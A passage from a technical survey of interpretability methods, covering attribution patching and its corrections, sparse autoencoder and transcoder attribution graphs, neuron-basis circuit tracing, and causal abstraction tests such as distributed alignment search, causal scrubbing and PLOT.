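Information flow routes use neither gradients nor interventions. Mueller and colleagues call the method non-causal and explain that it keeps an edge when the sender's output vector is very similar to the receiver's input vector. The receiver's input is a sum of senders' outputs, so a sender whose output closely resembles that sum probably contributed most of it.

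The method needs only an ordinary run of the model, but a component can contribute a lot to the activation without affecting which answer the model gives. If a head writes the same long vector on every IOI prompt, whichever name is correct, the similarity will be high, but patching the head from any counterfactual prompt will change nothing. Conversely, a short vector may decide whether the model answers "Mary" or "John". The method can therefore show where most of the activation comes from, but finding which part of it determines the answer still requires a patch or an estimate of one.

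### AtP\* and relevance patching

Most users of attribution patching estimate every effect, then run exact patches on only the components with the largest scores. Kramár and colleagues note that overestimates are then fairly harmless, since the exact patch exposes them. An important component with a score near zero is a bigger problem because users won't check it. The researchers' method, AtP\*, addresses two causes of such misses.

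Attention is one place where gradients can misestimate the effect of an intervention. A head uses the softmax function to turn match scores between queries and keys into attention weights, and softmax flattens out when one position takes nearly all the weight. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the other positions. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.015, about 3% of the true value.

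AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, the estimated total is 0, so a roughly 10% error in one part makes the component appear to have no effect. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking gradients through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the later layer in this example leaves only the direct effect of 1, so the average is no longer zero.

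Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than alternatives such as patching random groups, and AtP\* found more of the ones it missed. The attention fix accounted for most of the improvement in their example with attention components. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. To check for missed components, they propose setting aside the top-ranked ones, patching random subsets of the rest, and using the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing.

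Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, describe relevance patching (RelP) as attribution patching with propagation coefficients in place of gradients. The coefficients come from the rules used in layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the parts that contributed to it. For y = min(1, 2a) at the clean point a = 1, the whole output of 1 comes from a, so a proportional rule gives a coefficient of 1/1 = 1. With a counterfactual of a′ = 0, multiplying by a′ − a = −1 gives the correct change of −1, where the gradient gave 0. But if the counterfactual were a′ = ½, y would stay at 1 and the rule would wrongly estimate a change of −½.

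### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask where the error comes from in general. Write δ for a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The exact effect minus the estimate is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term measures the curvature of M in the direction of the patch. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size if the curvature changes smoothly. For example, if M = a² and a is patched from 1 to 0, attribution patching estimates the change in M as −2. With H = 2 and δ = −1, the correction is ½ · 2 · (−1)² = 1, which brings the estimate to the exact value of −1.

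An obvious shortcut is to use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, f. But the neuron's output then passes through the rest of the network. If g stands for that later computation, the curvature of g(f(z)) is

g″(f(z)) · f′(z)² + g′(f(z)) · f″(z)

The shortcut uses only the local curvature, f″(z), and omits g″. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

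They take this to show that AtP\* and similar repairs are incomplete. That seems plausible, since the only step AtP\* handles exactly is the softmax immediately after a query or key. But they left AtP\* and RelP out of their comparisons because those methods work on different units, so they haven't shown that their own correction is more accurate than either.

To compute the curvature term, they take the gradient and differentiate it again along δ, which avoids building the full matrix H. This costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. For larger patches, they split δ into K equal steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². The table gives the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

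| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The largest error reduction in the larger models was 82%, on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, and it took five steps, or about ten backward passes per head. On factual recall, the same procedure removed less than a tenth of the error. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. A single step can also change nothing in flat regions. For y = min(1, 2a) at a = 1, the gradient and curvature are both 0, so one step has no effect, while five steps give −0.8.

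Better estimates can change which components a researcher notices. One head in GPT-2 Small had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The corrected estimate ranked it 12th.

The correction's extra computation is harder to justify, so Zhang and Wang's diagnosis of where errors come from may be more useful than the correction itself. They count this computation per head and per prompt, but an exact patch of one head takes only a forward pass, which requires less computation than a backward pass and leaves no error to correct. They suggest correcting only components whose curvature term is large compared with the original estimate. But computing that ratio already requires the curvature term, so this seems to save work mainly when the correction has several steps.

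### Spending a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Guided-AP, uses its compute budget for exact patches instead. Each patch measures a component's true effect, and therefore the error in its gradient estimate. If errors on a prompt tend to go in the same direction, a few measured errors can be used to correct the estimates for unpatched components.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP first patches a small sample of components chosen from across the range of estimated effects. It adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component, then uses the rest of the budget to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the largest components alone, adding it to the other estimates made them worse in eight of nine settings.

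With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, a larger model than most work of this kind uses. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP also had lower error than the second-order corrections at the settings tested.

On single prompts, both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the practical gain for finding a circuit is smaller than these figures suggest. The correction mostly improves estimates for the many neurons with small effects, which matters more for measuring how an effect is spread across a layer than for finding its main causes.

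Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in the estimated effects of some attention heads on one set of factual prompts. They then used each measured head's average error to correct its average estimated effect on new prompts, without further patching. The measured heads made up only 13% to 18% of the total, and the rest kept their original estimates, but the average error over all heads fell by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On IOI in the 7-billion-parameter model, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because it had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical of the rest.

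## How do attribution graphs trace a computation through learned features?

Heads and MLP blocks would be hard to describe even if patching were perfectly accurate, because each has many unrelated functions across ordinary text. Many single neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. If that is right, a list of important neurons reveals little about what the network computed. Researchers responded by training a second network to find more meaningful units, called features.

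### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i, the amount of that direction in x. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. Training shrinks ε and penalises feature activations, so most activations are 0 on any given input. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

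In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M and treated each feature and each error term ε as a node in a circuit. They estimated the nodes' indirect effects from gradients and kept those with the largest effects. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. To keep the labelling manageable, however, they raised the threshold for the circuit they interpreted. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour.

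The labels were still useful. Marks and colleagues took a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions but relied mainly on gender, and ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

An SAE splits a vector into sparse features but doesn't show how an MLP block computed that vector. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to predict the block's output from its input. Each feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to another, so a researcher can calculate how one feature feeds another without passing through the MLP's own nonlinearity. Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both at six places in an image generator, and for the same number of active features the transcoders did as well as the SAEs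 or modestly better.

### Building a graph for one prompt

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. They then build a graph for one prompt and one output token:

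1. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's reconstruction. Add the remaining error back as a fixed vector, called an error node.
2. Freeze the attention patterns (each head's attention weights) and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values on this prompt.
3. Compute the effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output.
4. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
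5. Group features that play similar roles, label the groups by hand, and test the resulting account by intervening in the original model.

Steps 1 and 2 produce a "local replacement model". Between features, this model is linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them would be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The edges into a feature add up to its input, which must exceed a threshold for the feature to become active. This is gradient-times-input applied to a network that the researchers have made linear so that the scores add up exactly.

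Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values, scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply them along every path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", the path has a strength of 0.2. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold. Because the method uses absolute values, two paths with opposite effects both count as influential, even if they cancel.

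### What a perfect match leaves open

The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on the prompt it was built for, because error nodes add whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP output should be 1 and the transcoder gives 0.9, the error node adds 0.1. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these errors are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input.

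A transcoder with no error can still have learned a different mechanism from the original network's, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a transcoder replaces the last step of the toy network, y = min(1, a + b). On ordinary inputs, a and b are either both 0 or both 1, so a single feature that copies a to y is always correct. The graph would show an edge from a and none from b. Setting a to 0 when x = 1 would reveal the mistake, because the transcoder predicts 0 while the original step still gives 1. Setting a to 1 when x = 0 would not reveal it, because both give 1.

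An attribution graph therefore shows attributions inside a substitute model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the graph explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. Evidence about the original model has to come from interventions on it.

Attribution graphs leave out some of the computation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what produced them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can affect the output. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, so an ordinary graph of a confident answer doesn't show them.

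Freezing attention creates a larger gap, because the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. Haiku predicts "Sally" when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The IOI circuit would pose the same problem, since its S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Mover Heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

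### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two branches meet at "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them, and then changed groups of features in the original model:

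| Change in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| suppress "say a capital" | the model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | the model answers "Sacramento" |

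For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the "Texas" features, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses something like a state variable on this prompt, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. The test doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much through the memorised link.

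The researchers also often had to intervene strongly to change an answer, pushing features to negative multiples of their original values rather than just switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to find some effect, but they don't easily explain why suppressing "Dallas" does not affect the "say a capital" features.

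Some of these experiments are almost certain to confirm the graph. The intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention at its original values. The direct effect of one feature on another is then calculated in nearly the same way as the edge between them, so the experiment can hardly contradict that edge. The real test is whether effects continue through later steps, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. But with attention held fixed, the test can't detect effects that work by changing where an attention head attends.

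The attribution graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 separates a path that computes the last digit from paths that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions supported the division into paths, but not a precise account of what each feature does.

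### How closely the substitute follows the original

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the transcoder and the model's attention layers must perform the whole computation. In this setup, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test is demanding because small errors accumulate from layer to layer and because Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, on which the original model gave its prediction a probability above 80%.

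Two other scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The first is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and input tokens, weighted by each node's influence. The second is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph scored 80% on the first and 61% on the second, while a graph built from ordinary transcoders scored 78% and 37%.

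Cross-layer features make attribution graphs easier to read by shortening the paths. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which cross-layer transcoders merged into features at layer 1. But if the original model passes the information through seven steps, the shorter graph has the wrong structure.

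To check how well graphs predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared each ablation's effect on later features with the influence in the graph and found a substantial rank correlation of 0.72, although some of it may come from direct effects that the procedure almost guarantees.

In a stricter test, researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Agreement fell over later layers and was slightly lower for larger transcoders. A graph is therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

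Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model computes.

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, but still relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of compute, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 3,844 hours on an H100 AI processor for a 9-billion-parameter model.

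### The return to individual neurons

Learned features would be hard to justify if the model's own neurons worked as well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with the entries of an MLP block's output vector, not with the hidden activations that the block mixes to produce that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden activations instead made subject-verb agreement circuits about 100 times smaller.

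Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features by scoring neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. The resulting neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as the SAE ones. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders beat neurons, but their neuron baseline only set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team didn't report running the same tracing algorithm on neurons.

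Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama. The tracing selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, and rescaling five of the six changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This replication did not use a substitute model, but it still relied on human judgement to choose and group the neurons.

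In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case against superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how strictly a single job is defined and how many weak activations are included. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

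The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes interventions. Its model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a few specialised MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Using the description, a second model could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely concerns the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

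The sparsity result holds only partly in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person tracing a computation has to examine each of these neurons, so larger models may still be harder to understand.

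*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

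*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Tracing through neurons avoids training a transcoder and leaves no error nodes, but building the graph still doesn't intervene on the model. Arora and colleagues calculate their scores by replacing the nonlinear steps with linear ones and freezing the attention patterns. Their edges therefore still need testing in the original model, and the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did.

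## How does causal abstraction test a claim about the algorithm?

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether changing one of its intermediate results has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. With a circuit or an attribution graph, researchers instead find the important parts first and then work out what algorithm those parts might run.

### The carry in 17 + 25

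A network that adds two-digit numbers might use the method children learn at school. For 17 + 25, this means adding the ones digits (7 + 5 = 12), writing down the 2, carrying the 1, and adding it to the tens digits (1 + 2 + 1 = 4) to get 42.

A researcher suspects that a certain group of features holds the carry. To test this, the researcher needs a second sum with a different carry, such as 30 + 47, which has none. If the algorithm keeps everything from 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer becomes 32. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25 and patches in the features' activations from 30 + 47. The network passes the test for this pair if it also outputs 32.

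This is a demanding test because 32 is the right answer to neither sum. Other outputs would suggest that the features hold something else:

| What the patched features hold | Output |
|---|---|
| the carry | 32 |
| nothing the network uses | 42 |
| both ones digits | 37 |
| the sum of the tens digits, before the carry | 82 |
| the whole answer | 77 |

Activation patching alone would show that the features matter in every row except the second. The algorithm also predicts which change should occur.

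A pair of sums tests much less when both have a carry or neither does. For example, 28 + 36 also has a carry, so patching from it should leave the answer at 42, which would happen even if the features did nothing. With random ones digits, 50.5% of pairs are like this, so a component with no effect would pass on about half of all pairs. A score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline.

### The definition

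*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. An alignment between the models assigns a separate part of the network to each of the algorithm's variables and includes a map τ from that part's activations to the variable's values. In the addition example, τ would turn the features' activations into a carry of 0 or 1. The alignment ignores any unassigned part of the network.

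The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment covers,

τ(state of N on x after i) = state of A on τ(x) after τ(i)

In other words, the researcher gets the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

The alignment can't cover every possible intervention. If a researcher set a carry feature to 1,000, a value it never takes, the alignment wouldn't determine whether that meant a carry of 0 or 1. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which only insert values that occur on real inputs. They run the model on a base input (17 + 25) and set one variable to the value it takes on a source input (30 + 47). In the network, this is activation patching. They make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the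 outputs.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable V aligned with a part h of the network, and n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) · Σ over pairs [N(b, with h from s) = A(b, with V from s)]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

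In the toy network y = min(1, a + b), interchange interventions can separate algorithms that attribution scores could not. Two candidate algorithms copy the input x into variables A and B, which are aligned with a and b. One outputs A OR B, and the other outputs A AND B. Patching a gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for the OR algorithm but 50% for the AND algorithm, because the AND algorithm predicts the wrong output whenever the base and source inputs differ.

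An algorithm that copies x into a single variable V and outputs V also scores 100%, as the OR does, if V is aligned with a and b together. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is less detailed. Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment combines three such simplifications: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. A perfect score can therefore rule out an algorithm like the AND, but it doesn't show that only one algorithm fits.

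### Distributed alignment search

Early tests aligned each variable with a set of whole neurons, which fails if the network spreads a variable over neurons that also hold something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

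h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. We can test whether h₁ holds x₁ using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, x₁ changes to 1 and the output becomes "true". In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is still "false" and the test fails.

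The failure comes from the choice of coordinates. If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation:

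1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Run the network on the base and the source, and multiply both hidden vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed.
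6. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA.

If P stands for the first k rows of R, steps 2 to 4 replace the base vector h_b with

h_b + PᵀP(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source vector. This moves the base vector to the source's position within a k-dimensional subspace and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any invertible function can take the place of the rotation. The remaining coordinates then include activity that has no effect on behaviour. A more flexible function can find more complicated representations, but it also makes the test easier to pass.

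Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes four objects and decides whether the first two have the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found an alignment for both equality checks with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. These scores come from the pairs used for training.

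They then tested whether the subspace for "the first pair is equal" encoded that relation or just the identities of the objects. When they trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside the subspace, IIA stayed at chance. The network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

The same check gave a different result in a version of BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the algorithm's variable was whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation could isolate a single word's identity inside it, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace seems to have stored the two words separately. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the variable passed the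 test even though the network may not have computed the relation by that point.

### What Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca

DAS needs a separate search for each value of k, which is impractical when a hidden vector has thousands of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k during training. It starts with a soft boundary between the k swapped coordinates and the rest, then gradually sharpens it.

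They applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
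| whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two fit well and are compatible, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the hidden vector's dimensions. The last two scored not far above their baselines. But Wu and colleagues searched only from the amount onward. The range comes earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could store it there, where the search would have missed it.

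A learned rotation might also fit accidental structure. In a version of the model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer. Wu and colleagues distinguished this from the real result by testing each rotation in new conditions without retraining it. In the random model, IIA fell to 0 in every test. In Alpaca, a rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

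These transfer tests are better evidence than the original scores. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show that Alpaca has no other representation of the task, because a search covers only the algorithms someone thought of and the representations a rotation can find.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by randomising everything that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure in *Causal Abstraction*. The researcher again matches parts of the network to an algorithm's variables, then works backward from the output and replaces the value on every connection:

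- If the connection plays no role in the hypothesis, its new value comes from a random input.
- If the connection does play a role, its new value comes from a random input that gives the receiving variable the same value as the original input does.

For 17 + 25, the carry features could take their activations from 28 + 36, which also has a carry, while unrelated parts could take theirs from any sum. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 42. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

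Scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same when each variable's value is preserved, while an interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable's value produces the particular new answer predicted. The algorithm has a smaller role in scrubbing because the researcher uses it only to determine which inputs count as equivalent and never intervenes on it.

Suppose we wrongly hypothesize that the toy network outputs a AND b. Scrubbing replaces a only with values from inputs that have the same x, so a, b and y never change and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions give an IIA of 50%, which reveals the mistake.

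Scrubbing tests the rest of the network more strictly. An interchange intervention leaves all other parts at their base values, so they can affect the output in ways the hypothesis doesn't mention. For example, the one-variable account of Alpaca passed without specifying how the model checks the upper limit. Scrubbing would randomise any part the hypothesis leaves out, and performance would fall if that part mattered.

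### PLOT

Boundless DAS removed the search over k, but researchers still have to train a rotation at each layer and position where a variable might be. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows down these locations without using gradients.

PLOT compares the effects of changing a variable in the algorithm with the effects of changing a location in the network. For example, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. PLOT records such changes over many pairs of inputs to give each variable a signature. It then patches each candidate location, such as a layer, a neuron or a group of directions, on the same pairs and records how the network's output probabilities change. A location that holds the carry should have a signature similar to the carry's.

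PLOT matches all the variables and locations together using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with the least total effort. Each variable has an equal amount of weight to distribute among the locations, and sending weight to a location takes more effort the further its signature is from the variable's. The locations that receive the most weight are the best candidates. Chang and colleagues use separate pairs to decide how many of these locations to patch and how strongly, then measure IIA on a third set. PLOT can also work in stages, first choosing a layer and then searching within it.

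They compared PLOT with DAS on three tasks, and on two of them they also used PLOT to choose where to run DAS:

| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | Full DAS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparing two pairs of objects, small network | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not tested | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| adding binary numbers, small recurrent network | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
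| multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

The addition network reads two four-digit binary numbers from right to left, one pair of digits at a time. In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, PLOT located each of the three internal carries where a person would expect it, in the network's state just after the network had read the digits that produce that carry.

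On Gemma, PLOT seems more useful for guiding DAS than for replacing it. A simpler method, which learns a mask over the main directions of variation in each layer, reached 85.7% accuracy in 15 minutes. PLOT alone took over four times as long to reach almost the same accuracy. Combining PLOT with DAS was 20 times faster than the full search and about two percentage points less accurate.

### Sorting inputs by whether the algorithm fits

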